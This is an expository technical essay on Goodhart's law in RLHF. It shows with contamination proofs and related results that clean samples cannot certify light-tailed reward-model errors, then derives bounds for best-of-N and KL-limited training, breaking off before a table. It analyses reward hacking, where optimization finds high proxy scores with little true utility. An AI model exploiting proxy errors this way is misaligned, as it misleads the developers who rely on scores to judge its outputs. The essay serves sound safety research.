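# Why samples of ordinary outputs cannot certify that a proxy's errors are light-tailed

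## Proxy errors, their tails, and why tail shape matters

People who build AI systems can seldom measure directly what they want from them, so they optimize a substitute score, called a proxy, and rely on high-scoring outputs also being good. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. How badly a proxy fails depends on its errors, especially on how often very large ones occur. A developer can sample thousands of ordinary outputs before optimizing anything, but those outputs contain few or no very large errors. Can such a sample still justify confidence that very large errors are rare enough to ignore?

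### A chatbot and its reward model

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives accurate, helpful answers, and starts from a language model that already writes passable ones. This model is the base policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual next step. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a second neural network, the reward model, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people pick. In the standard version, the probability of picking the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the second answer's score. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

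Let U be the reward model's score for a response and V its true utility, meaning how good the response is for the company's purposes. Nobody observes V directly. The proxy error is X = U − V. If the chatbot invents a citation and the reward model scores the answer three points above its true utility, X is 3. Negative errors make good answers look worse than they are, but positive errors are the dangerous kind because any search for high U also favors high X.

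The company can search in two ways. Best-of-N sampling leaves the chatbot as it is: the base policy writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest U. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, usually by maximizing the average score minus a penalty, E[U] − β·KL. The penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy P has moved from the base policy Q:

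KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y)/Q(y) ), summed over responses y.

A policy that drops half of the base policy's responses (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence from the base policy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 5.9 for a thousand candidates and 12.8 for a million.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. This means the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential. A light-tailed distribution has an exponential bound, P(X > x) ≤ C·e^(−tx), for some positive C and t. Four standard cases illustrate the difference.

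| Error distribution | Tail | P(X > x) for large x | One output in 1,000 exceeds | One in 1,000,000 exceeds | One in 1,000,000,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | light | roughly e^(−x²/2) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, scale 1 | light | e^(−x) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 for ln X | heavy | roughly e^(−(ln x)²/2) | 22 | 116 | about 400 |
| Power law, a = 3, minimum 1 | heavy | x^(−3) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

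The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. In the lognormal row, the errors at one in a thousand are twice the size of the power law's, even though a lognormal tail is eventually lighter than any power law's. "Heavy" and "light" describe how the tail eventually falls, which does not by itself determine how large the errors are at any given depth.

Best-of-N depends on the largest error among the N samples, so it matters how fast that maximum grows with N. For Gaussian errors it grows like σ√(2 ln N), which gives 3.7σ at N = 1,000 and 5.3σ at N = 1,000,000. This formula slightly overestimates the maximum. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, include the standard correction term, which lowers the figures to 3.1σ and 4.8σ. For a power law with tail probability x^(−a), the maximum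 is near the x where N·x^(−a) = 1, so it grows like N^(1/a). With a = 3, it is about 10 at N = 1,000 and 100 at N = 1,000,000.

So a thousandfold larger search makes the worst Gaussian error about 1.5 times as large and the worst power-law error ten times as large. The two distributions have nearly the same standard deviation (1 and 0.87), so a developer who looked only at standard deviation would see little difference between them. The worst power-law error also varies much more from batch to batch. It exceeds 46 in about one of every hundred batches of 1,000, while the worst Gaussian error exceeds about 4.3 equally often.

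There is a continuum in between. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses tails of the form e^(−x^θ), where θ = 2 behaves like a Gaussian, θ = 1 is the exponential, and anything below 1 is heavy. The maximum of N draws grows like (ln N)^(1/θ). At θ = 1/2, that is about 48 for a thousand draws and 191 for a million.

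### What the chosen answer is worth

A large error does no harm if a large utility comes with it, so the outcome depends on V as well as X. Suppose first that V and X are independent standard Gaussians. The highest score among a million answers is then about 6.7, and on average half of that is utility, with V about 3.4. The company gets less utility than the score indicates, but still a far better answer than an average one. If X instead follows the power law with a = 3, the top-scoring answer is almost always the one with the error near 100. Since the error carries no information about V, that answer is about as good as a random one.

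Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Whether or Where?* for bounded utilities and errors independent of utility. With Gaussian errors, expected utility rises to the best attainable value as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below that value. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to the base policy's average, no matter how much it first improved.

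El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, independently reached a similar conclusion and show how little a high correlation over ordinary cases helps. For power-law errors, they suggest as a rule of thumb selecting no less than the top fraction √(ρ^(−2) − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over ordinary cases. At ρ = 0.99, this means selecting at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also has a power-law tail, and it is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes more reliable at the top, since an extreme score then usually reflects an extreme success. The outcome therefore depends on how the tails of X and V compare, and the bad combination is a heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed utility.

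### The theorems on KL-limited training

For reinforcement learning the heavy-tailed case is worse, at least in principle. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has average proxy reward above M and KL divergence from the base policy below ε. If true utility is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps average utility near the base policy's value. Policies can then have arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in utility, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

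If rewards follow the power law with a = 3, the average is 1.5 and one response in 10¹² scores above 10,000. A new policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has an average reward about 15 higher and a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the threshold is instead 1,000,000 and the frequency is one in 100,000, the average reward still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. This happens because raising the threshold increases the rewards above it much faster than it increases the KL divergence needed to produce them at a given frequency.

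Kwa and colleagues show that for any light-tailed reward, a limit on KL divergence also limits average reward. With exponential rewards of scale 1, producing responses with rewards above 10,000 one time in a thousand requires a divergence of about 10 nats, and raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence required. With Gaussian rewards, it requires about 50,000 nats. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a divergence of d nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2d), so 0.02 nats can raise it by at most 0.2σ.

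These results show that the bad policies exist, but not that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think that in many runs it wouldn't. A reader of the companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that a system would normally have to sample extreme responses during training to learn to produce them, and anyone watching the rewards could catch them as outliers. The author accepted the criticism and softened one claim from "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect. Best-of-N gives some protection because it can pick only from what the base policy writes. Zhang and colleagues show that for tails of the e^(−x^θ) type, its reward gain stays of order (ln N)^(1/θ) and does not blow up at small divergence.

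If the error X and the utility V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as the developers relax the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for a cruder model of optimization, which keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold and then raises the threshold. As the threshold rises, expected utility returns to average if the error is heavy-tailed and utility is sufficiently lighter-tailed, but grows without limit if the error has a tail lighter than every exponential.

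### Independence is a separate assumption

Those good outcomes require independence as well as light tails, because a light tail limits how large errors get but does not determine which answers have them.

Kwa and colleagues give a compact counterexample. Let V be a standard Gaussian. Let the error be Gaussian with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet a very high score now nearly always belongs to a middling answer with a lucky error, because the noise reaches high values far more often than V does. Expected utility settles at a fixed level when it should have grown without limit. (The paper puts that level at 0. Working the integral through gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, but the point survives.)

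Selecting harder on the proxy can also make outcomes worse, rather than just failing to improve them. Gui and colleagues show that if Gaussian errors have their largest spread at some low level of utility, best-of-N converges on that level, which can lie below what a random pick would give. For the chatbot, this would happen if the reward model's errors varied most on bad answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with power-law errors whose tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes. Selection then drives the expected value of the goal to minus infinity, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal.

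Dependence between utility and error doesn't always make selection harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that when the two are jointly Gaussian and utility varies more than error, selection keeps raising utility whatever the correlation between them. In their heavy-tailed example, selection drives utility to its minimum, and among the power laws they consider, the lighter ones make utility collapse faster. The outcome therefore depends on both tail shape and how utility and error are related, and Kwa and colleagues themselves think independence fails in practice.

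### The limited-search argument

Tail shape matters because a light tail seems to make even an imperfect proxy safe to use. Every real search is finite, so it meets errors of only limited size, and developers can work out in advance how large those will be. With Gaussian errors, they could estimate σ from a thousand ordinary answers, cap the search at a million candidates, and expect a worst error of about 5σ. Searching somewhat more than planned would barely change this estimate. Doubling the √(2 ln N) figure requires raising N to the fourth power, so a developer who meant to stop at 10⁶ candidates would have to search 10²⁴ to double the worst error.

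With a power law of a = 3, doubling takes only eight times as many candidates. In KL-limited training the cap may not bind, since the policy in the example above reaches rewards of 10,000 within 0.02 nats, a far smaller KL divergence than that of best-of-2. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its premise that the tail is light.

Gui and colleagues quantify the limited-search idea for best-of-N. If two reward models differ only in how their top-scoring fraction δ of answers relates to true utility, the expected utilities they deliver differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of utility. For a defect confined to the top millionth, that is 0.1% of the range at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 1,000,000. The defect does little harm until N approaches 1/δ, but it is also hard to detect with fewer samples than that, since a thousand answers will most likely include none from the top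 millionth. A developer who searches no further than the sample went therefore has little to fear from the unseen part, but one who wants to search further needs information the sample doesn't contain.

There are reasons to doubt the premise for some systems. The companion post notes that agents exploiting bugs in physics simulators have produced values thousands of times larger than normal, and that financial returns and wealth are heavy-tailed, which matters for any agent whose reward is money. Kwa and colleagues did find scores consistent with light tails in current open reward models, but they measured the models' scores rather than their errors.

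### Extremal Goodhart

The worry that situations where the proxy takes an extreme value may be very unlike the ordinary ones where people observed how it relates to the goal predates the theorems. Scott Garrabrant named it "extremal Goodhart" in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed it. The paper distinguishes it from "regressional" Goodhart, the shortfall that any noisy measure produces under selection, as in the example above where half of the score was real.

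They divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. One is model insufficiency, where a learned relation is a good approximation over the observed range but a poor one beyond it, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of curve. The other is a change of regime, where the relation itself is different beyond that range. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, an error that calibration in moderate wind would not reveal, however careful. Similarly, a reward model might be right to score longer answers higher over the lengths that annotators saw, but keep adding points for length in a fifty-page answer. Such failures, taken over all the answers the chatbot could write and weighted by how likely the base policy is to write them, make up the upper tail of X. Extremal Goodhart explains why that tail need not continue the pattern of the bulk.

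### Heavy over what range?

Strictly speaking, no chatbot has a heavy-tailed error. A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so its error has a maximum, and a distribution with a maximum is light-tailed by definition.

Because the number of possible responses is finite, a proxy's errors are bounded and therefore formally light-tailed, but this offers no reassurance when a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^2,250 responses of 500 tokens. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the values it can take. The useful definition is heaviness over the range that optimization can reach. A power law cut off at 100,000 is formally light-tailed, yet the policy that gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats works against it almost unchanged.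 A formally heavy-tailed distribution can also behave like a light-tailed one over that range. Gui and colleagues tested errors from a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is formally heavy-tailed with tail index 30, and found no downturn in utility at any N up to 512.

### What a certificate would have to guarantee

A certificate here means a procedure that takes a sample of ordinary outputs and returns either "the tail is light" or no verdict. It must return "light" at most, say, 5% of the time when the tail is heavy over the reachable range, and this must hold for every such heavy-tailed distribution the developers cannot rule out on other grounds. It must also return "light" reasonably often when the tail is light, since a procedure that never gives a verdict would meet the 5% cap but be useless.

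Knowing only that the error is light-tailed would not be enough either, because an exponential error with a scale of 1,000 is light-tailed and would still wreck the chatbot. A usable verdict must give a bound, P(X > x) ≤ C·e^(−tx), with stated values of C and t, that holds as far out as the planned search or training could go. The bound must apply to X, although the developers usually see only U. (In principle, a light-tailed U can occur when a heavy-tailed X and a heavy-tailed V cancel, which Kwa and colleagues consider possible but unusual.) The bound must also cover events too rare to expect in the sample, such as those with a probability of one in a million when the sample holds a thousand outputs, because a developer who never searches beyond the sample has no use for it. No procedure can meet this last requirement without further assumptions about the distribution.

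## Why no finite sample can prove that a tail is light

No statistic, however clever, and no finite sample, however large, can certify that a tail is light. For any sample size, there are heavy-tailed distributions whose samples almost always look exactly like samples from a light-tailed one. Any procedure that rarely certifies the heavy-tailed distributions as light-tailed must therefore rarely certify the light-tailed one too.

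### The contamination proof

Suppose the chatbot's developers can measure the error X directly, not just the score U, on n independent answers from the base policy. Their procedure takes those n values and either returns "light" or gives no verdict. Any procedure is allowed, including a randomized one, as long as it returns "light" with probability at most α, say 5%, for every heavy-tailed distribution.

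Take any light-tailed distribution Q, such as a standard Gaussian, and any heavy-tailed distribution H, such as the power law with a = 3. For a small positive η, define the mixture

P = (1 − η)·Q + η·H.

Each draw from P comes from H with probability η and from Q otherwise. However small η is, P is heavy-tailed, because its chance of exceeding x is at least η times H's chance, and e^(tx)·H(X > x) still goes to infinity when multiplied by a fixed η.

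With probability (1 − η)^n, all n draws come from Q, and the developers then hold an ordinary sample from Q. The procedure must therefore return "light" under P at least (1 − η)^n times as often as it does under Q. But P is heavy-tailed, so it can do this at most a fraction α of the time:

(1 − η)^n · Pr("light" under Q) ≤ Pr("light" under P) ≤ α,

and therefore

Pr("light" under Q) ≤ α / (1 − η)^n.

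The inequality holds for every positive η, and its left side doesn't depend on η. As η shrinks, the right side tends to α, so the procedure certifies the Gaussian at most 5% of the time. The developers could do equally well by ignoring the data and issuing a certificate at random 5% of the time.

Suppose n is 30,000 and η is one in ten million. Then (1 − η)^n is 0.997, which is the probability that a sample from the contaminated distribution contains nothing from H, and the probability of certifying the Gaussian is capped at 5.015%. With ten times as much data, the cap rises to 5.15%, but lowering η to one in a billion reduces it to 5.0015%. With η at one in ten million, a best-of-N search through ten million candidates would include at least one draw from H 63% of the time.

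Deciding during sampling when to stop doesn't help either, provided the procedure eventually stops. The argument applies to all certificates issued within the first m draws, however large m is.

### Proving that a tail is heavy is just as impossible

Suppose the developers want the opposite verdict, a proof that the tail is heavy, with at most a 5% chance of returning it for any light-tailed distribution. Discarding everything above some distant point M from the heavy-tailed H leaves a distribution with no values above M, so it is light-tailed.

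For the power law with a = 3 and M = 1,000, one draw in a billion exceeds M, and a sample of 30,000 contains such a draw with probability 0.00003. All other samples could equally have come from the cut-off version. The procedure therefore returns "heavy" for the true power law at most 5.003% of the time, and increasing M lowers this limit toward 5%.

This second failure should worry developers much less, since a power law cut off only at very large values can do nearly as much damage as one with no cutoff. Developers need to know how common errors of a given size are, and data can provide some evidence about that.

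### One large error can refute a bound, but small errors cannot confirm it

Stating the constants C and t in the exponential bound, as a usable verdict must, changes what a sample can do.

An error X is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if P(|X| > x) ≤ 2e^(−x²/(2σ²)) for every x. If this holds for a stated σ, the largest of 30,000 errors exceeds 5.3σ in at most 5% of samples. The chance that it exceeds 8σ is less than one in a billion, so a single error that large is enough to abandon the claim that the bound holds for that σ.

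However, no number of small errors can prove the claim. If one answer in ten million has an error of 100σ, the claim is badly false, but 99.7% of samples of 30,000 answers will contain no such error. If the claim is only that the error is sub-Gaussian with *some* scale, even the 8σ error doesn't refute it, because the claim could still hold with a larger σ.

| Claim about the error | Can a finite sample refute it? | Can a finite sample confirm it? |
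|---|---|---|
| The tail is light (constants unstated) | no | no |
| The tail is heavy | no | no |
| P(X > x) ≤ C·e^(−tx) for every x, with C and t stated | yes | no |
| No error ever exceeds 100 | yes, with a single draw | no |
| At most one answer in 1,000 has an error above 100 | yes | yes, at 95% confidence, with about 3,000 draws that all stay below 100 |

To "refute" or "confirm" a claim here means to do so with a small, stated chance of being wrong. The claim about one answer in 1,000 is the only one that data can confirm, because it concerns an event common enough to appear in the sample. The same holds for a bound that has to work only down to some depth p. Violating such a bound requires contamination of at least p, so the probability of certifying Q is at most about α/(1 − p)^n. With α = 5% and p = one in a million, this limit is 5.15% at n = 30,000 and reaches 100% at about three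 million draws.

Devroye and Lugosi (2002), in *Almost sure classification of densities*, find a similar division under a much weaker standard. They let the sample grow forever and require only that a rule make finitely many mistakes. Even so, no rule can determine whether a density has bounded support. If a number c is fixed in advance, however, a rule can determine whether the support lies within ±c, by answering yes until a draw lands outside and no from then on. If the support extends outside ±c, the rule is wrong until the first such draw, and nobody can know how long that will take.

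Devroye and Lugosi also show that a rule can identify log-concave densities, those whose logarithm is a concave function, and every log-concave density has a light tail. This is compatible with the contamination proof because no fixed sample size guarantees that the rule's answer is correct. Given a Gaussian containing one part in ten million of a power law, the rule could wrongly return "log-concave" for millions of draws before its output changed. Devroye and Lugosi point out that a property can be testable under their definition and untestable under a stricter one. A developer who has to decide today whether to start a search needs the property to be testable in the stricter sense.

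### Is the distribution unobservable?

Taleb and Pilpel (2004) make a broader argument in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*, a draft they never submitted to a journal. They argue that risk managers see outcomes but never the distribution that generates them. They call the problem a regress, because to know whether a sample is large enough, risk managers must know what kind of distribution it came from, which they can learn only from the sample.

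They compare four kinds of generator: a bounded one such as a die, a Gaussian, a Gaussian with rare large jumps, and one with tails so heavy that its mean doesn't exist. They point out that until the first jump arrives, the Gaussian with jumps can't be distinguished from the plain Gaussian by its output. This is the contamination argument with η as the jump probability, so the proof above shows that no statistic can certify that jumps are absent.

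But they go further, and claim that past data can never help anyone put a meaningful probability on a catastrophe, so that a risk manager can honestly say only "it might happen". This is too strong for independent draws from a fixed distribution. If jumps occurred once in a thousand draws, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 would be about one in ten trillion. A clean sample of that size all but rules out jumps that frequent, though it provides almost no evidence against jumps that occur once in ten million draws.

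We can also break the regress in one direction by stating a distribution first and checking whether the data contradict it. In Taleb and Pilpel's own example, the partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, blamed a "ten sigma event". A Gaussian model would produce such an event about once in several lifetimes of the universe, so the better explanation, as Taleb and Pilpel say, is that the model was wrong. Their pessimism is more convincing for generators that change unpredictably over time, which they also discuss. A proof about independent draws from one distribution doesn't cover those generators.

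They also concede that background knowledge can settle what data can't. A million coin tosses can't rule out that the coin will explode like a nuclear bomb on the next one, but physics can. Their conclusion assumes that the generator could be any of the four kinds, which they admit is controversial, and that nobody has an independent way of finding out which. For a proxy error, the first assumption is the main thing to argue about, because a developer who knows something about how the errors arise may be able to rule out jumps without observing their absence.

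### Related impossibility results

Bahadur and Savage (1956) applied a version of the contamination trick to means in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. They considered any family of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. For any test, they considered the lowest and highest probabilities of rejection among distributions with mean m, and proved that neither depends on m. A test that wrongly rejects "the mean is 0" at most 5% of the time therefore also rejects it at most 5% of the time when the mean is 1,000. This happens because mixing in one part in ten million of a distribution with mean ten billion raises the overall mean by 1,000 but leaves nearly every sample unchanged.

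Davidson (2010), in *Statistical Inference in the Presence of Heavy Tails*, shows how this affects the t-test. He takes a variable that equals 1/p² with a small probability p and is otherwise a standard Gaussian, then subtracts 1/p from every value to make the mean zero. With p = 1/100,000, nearly all draws lie close to −100,000, and one in 100,000 is close to ten billion. A sample of 1,000 misses the rare value 99% of the time. The t statistic is then about −3 million, and the test rejects the true hypothesis that the mean is zero with apparent certainty. Bootstrapping fails in the same way because it only resamples the data already collected.

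All the moments of this distribution are finite, so assuming that they exist doesn't help. A bound E|Z|^(1+θ) < K on some moment above the first does help, but Davidson stresses that the numerical values of K and θ must be known. As with sub-Gaussian errors, it isn't enough to know that such constants exist.

Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, discusses a one-sided version, in which no finite sample gives a nontrivial upper confidence bound for the mean of a non-negative variable. A lower bound is possible, since ignoring everything above a chosen cap cannot raise the mean. For a developer worried about average proxy error, a lower bound is less useful than an upper bound.

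A sample also can't settle whether a mean exists. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, says this question "faces fundamental difficulties" and cites Joseph Romano's 2004 work on nonparametric testing. The difficulty follows from the arguments above. Mixing in a tiny amount of a distribution with no mean leaves the mixture without a mean, and cutting off the tail far enough out gives a distribution a mean again. Either change can be too small for a sample of fixed size to detect reliably. Klar mentions two attempts at such tests, by Fedotenkov in 2013 and Trapani in 2016. At a fixed sample size, neither can guarantee an error rate over all distributions and also do better than chance.

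Klar also gives a real case in which passing a test confirmed very little. Earlier researchers had run goodness-of-fit tests on 40 losses from wind catastrophes and found no evidence against a power law. Klar plots estimates of the tail index above successively higher thresholds, and for a true power law the plot should be flat. Here the estimate goes from 0.79, which implies an infinite mean, to 2.89, which implies a finite mean and variance but is based on only ten losses.

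Even if the developers ask only about a search as large as their sample, rather than about the far tail, the problem has no general solution. *On the impossibility of estimating densities in the extreme tail* (Beirlant and Devroye, 1999) shows that for every method that uses n draws to estimate the density of the largest of n draws, there is a distribution on which the method's total error does not shrink to zero as n grows. Intuitively, the task is hard because n draws contain only one example of a maximum of n draws. Assuming a smooth curve with a single peak doesn't solve the problem, because the distribution on which the method fails can be infinitely differentiable and have only one peak.

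Sasaki and Wang (2022) assume much more in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*. Every distribution they consider has a tail close to a power law, so the tail is heavy by assumption, and they estimate only how heavy it is, using ξ = 1/a, the reciprocal of the tail index. They let the tail deviate from an exact power law by at most A·s^ρ, where s is the fraction of the distribution lying further out. If A is small or ρ is large, the tail is close to a power law even at less extreme values.

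They prove that any confidence interval that is valid across this whole family must be at least as long, up to a constant factor, as the largest bias that the permitted deviations can cause. That bias depends on A and ρ, which the researcher has to supply. Estimating them from the data requires further assumptions and loses the guarantee that the interval is valid across the family. As a rule of thumb, Sasaki and Wang choose values that cap the bias at 10% of the estimated ξ, which is sensible, but the 10% doesn't come from the sample. So even after assuming that the tail is roughly a power law, a researcher still needs numbers from outside the sample to say which power law it is.

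### What a best-of-N curve can show

A developer using best-of-N might try to avoid tails altogether by measuring how true utility changes as N grows and checking that it keeps rising. Gui and colleagues work out exactly what such a curve depends on. Give each answer a rank q, the fraction of the base policy's answers that score below it. If scores are continuous, the ranks of N independent answers are uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of them is below q only if all N are, which has probability q^N, so its density is N·q^(N−1). Writing m(q) for the average true utility of answers at rank q, the expected utility of best-of-N is

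W(N) = ∫₀¹ m(q)·N·q^(N−1) dq.

As N grows, the weight N·q^(N−1) concentrates near q = 1. At N = 64, 47% of it is already in the top hundredth.

The scores do not appear in this formula, because best-of-N uses only their order. Passing every score through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1 would make a heavy-tailed proxy bounded, but best-of-N would still pick the same answers. So we can learn little about best-of-N from the tail of U alone, because the performance of best-of-N depends on whether m(q) falls as q approaches 1. The error's tail matters when the score is utility plus independent error, because it then determines how m behaves near q = 1. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the scores themselves do matter, because training maximizes their average.

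The value of one more candidate is

W(N + 1) − W(N) = ∫ q^N·(1 − q) dm(q).

A new answer changes the result only if it beats the current best. The factor q^N·(1 − q) is the probability that the current best ranks below q and the new answer ranks above q, and it is largest at q = N/(N + 1). Whether the thousandth or so candidate raises or lowers W therefore depends mostly on whether m is rising or falling around the top thousandth. Gui and colleagues also prove that W never has more turning points than m. If m has a single peak, so does W, and a developer can safely stop at the first N that brings no improvement. But m must have a single peak over the whole range up to q = 1, and a pool of K answers gives very little information about m above q = 1 − 1/K.

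The paper's "invisible tails" lemma covers that unseen part. If a defect in m is confined to the top fraction δ, it changes the result only when the best of N answers falls in that fraction. The limited-search bound in the previous section comes from this lemma.

The paper's contamination proposition applies the same idea to errors. The first case has bounded utility and independent Gaussian error, for which W rises toward the best attainable utility. In the second, a power-law error replaces the Gaussian error in a random fraction η of answers. If the two searches share the same utilities and Gaussian errors, they pick the same answer unless at least one of the N answers has a replaced error, which happens with probability at most N·η. Their expected utilities therefore differ by at most N·η times the range of utility, or 0.01% of the range when η is one in ten million and N = 1,000.

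As N grows without limit, though, the contaminated search falls back to the base policy's average, as it would if all errors followed a power law, because even very rare power-law errors eventually account for almost all of the highest scores. The two curves are almost identical over any range the developers could feasibly test, but the gap between them eventually equals the entire gain that selection was supposed to produce.

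A corollary does not require the additive model. For any m, any budget K and any tolerance γ, there is another m whose best-of-N values match the original's to within γ for every N up to K, but then approach the new m's overall average as N grows. So a best-of-N curve that rises all the way to K can still decline later.

Gui and colleagues rightly tell developers not to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. They also recommend that, before choosing N, developers identify the limiting slope of the error's tail by plotting how fast the scores of poor answers thin out. This is harder to reconcile with their own theorems, because a finite pool shows the slope only over the range of scores it contains. In the contaminated model, the limiting slope is zero for every positive η, yet a plot of 30,000 errors would look purely Gaussian 99.7% of the time.

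### Are these only worst cases?

A natural objection is that mathematicians built these distributions to defeat statistical procedures, whereas distributions found in nature are not designed this way. Every test also fails to detect some differences. For example, no sample can distinguish a mean of zero from a mean of one billionth, but people still find it useful to measure means.

Confusing a mean of zero with a mean of one billionth is harmless, because the two distributions have nearly the same consequences. A contaminated distribution can be just as hard to tell from the original and still have very different consequences. Q and P assign almost identical probabilities to every event in a sample of 30,000, but a strong enough search produces a good chatbot under one and a useless chatbot under the other.

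The mixture describes any reward model that behaves regularly on nearly all answers and fails completely on a rare kind, perhaps because an unusual string of characters triggers a bug, so it need not be exotic. Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge fails this way. The proof also doesn't tailor P to a particular procedure, since the same mixture works against all of them. And even if nothing in nature favors extreme scores, an optimizer selects for them.

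Still, the objection is right that the theorems don't make heavy tails likely, and plenty of clean samples presumably do come from light-tailed errors. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds with no restriction on the distribution. If developers assume a restriction, for instance that the error is either Gaussian or a power law from the first draw onward, ordinary tests work well, but the developers then have to defend that assumption.

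A Bayesian can do without a guarantee over all distributions by putting a prior probability on each and updating it with the data, but a sample of ordinary answers can barely change that prior. Suppose the developers assign a 50% probability to the error being purely Gaussian and 50% to one answer in ten million having an error too large to overlook. After 30,000 answers without such an error, the odds in favor of the pure Gaussian are 1 to 0.997, so its probability has risen from 50% to 50.07%. If they had started at 90%, it would have risen to 90.03%.

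Suppose they spread their uncertainty about η more widely, keeping 50% on the pure Gaussian and distributing the rest evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over contamination rates from one in a hundred to one in a trillion. The 30,000 clean answers then raise the probability of the pure Gaussian to about 58%, mostly by ruling out rates above one in 30,000. Thirty million clean answers would raise it to about 70%. The remaining rates are too low for the sample to detect, so their weight depends almost entirely on the prior.

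At the other extreme, a developer who considers only Gaussians with unknown σ will be certain of a light tail after any sample. Even an enormous error would only increase the estimate of σ. The certainty comes entirely from the prior, which isn't necessarily a fault. For example, the assumption that coins don't explode is an excellent prior, but it is based on physics rather than on coin tosses.

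## What a clean sample does guarantee about selected or trained outputs

Given the impossibility results, data can confirm only that an event happens no more often than some rate. A clean sample can therefore put an upper bound on how often an optimized chatbot gives bad answers, provided that the optimization can't make rare answers common. Best-of-N meets this condition as long as N is small compared with the sample size. Training with a limit on KL divergence often doesn't, because real training runs often reach divergences large enough to make rare answers common.

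### The 3/n bound

Suppose the developers call an answer bad if its error exceeds some threshold. They check n independent answers from the base policy and find no bad ones. If the base policy gives bad answers with probability q, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − q)^n. This falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, q is at most 3/n, whatever the shape of the tail. For n = 30,000, that bound is one in ten thousand.

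The developers don't have to choose the threshold beforehand. They can use the largest error in the sample, and the same 3/n bound holds for the probability of exceeding it. One bad answer among the n raises the bound only to about 4.7/n.

These guarantees require a check that reliably catches bad answers. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The sampled prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts users will send.

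### Carrying the bound through best-of-N

Best-of-N can return a bad answer only if at least one of its N candidates is bad. If each candidate is bad with probability q, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at one in ten thousand, it is 1% for N = 100, 9.5% for N = 1,000 and 95% for N = 30,000. The last figure is 95% because q was defined as the rate at which 30,000 draws would include a bad answer 95% of the time.

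These are worst cases, in which a bad answer outscores every good one. If bad answers had the same score distribution as good ones, best-of-N would return them at the base rate q. But selection favors large positive errors, so developers should plan for the worst case.

Some prompts will draw bad answers more often than others, and q is an average over prompts. The bound still holds on average, because 1 − (1 − q)^N is concave in q, so variation between prompts can only lower its average. But it doesn't hold for each prompt individually, and one prompt in ten thousand could get a bad answer every time.

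To keep the risk below r, the developers need roughly 3N/r clean answers. For a 1% risk at N = 1,000, that is 300,000, or 300 times the size of the search. The risk looks lower when calculated before any sampling. Whatever q is, the chance that 30,000 answers are all clean and a later search of 1,000 then includes a bad one is at most 1.2%. But that figure covers a single search. A deployed chatbot runs the search for every user with the same q, and if q is one in ten thousand, up to 9.5% of users could get bad answers.

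### Carrying it through KL-limited training

For a trained policy, the tool is the data-processing inequality, which states that lumping outcomes together never increases the KL divergence. Lump all responses into two classes, bad and acceptable. If the trained policy gives bad answers with probability p and its KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

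The table gives the largest p this allows, next to the worst case for a best-of-N search with about the same KL divergence.

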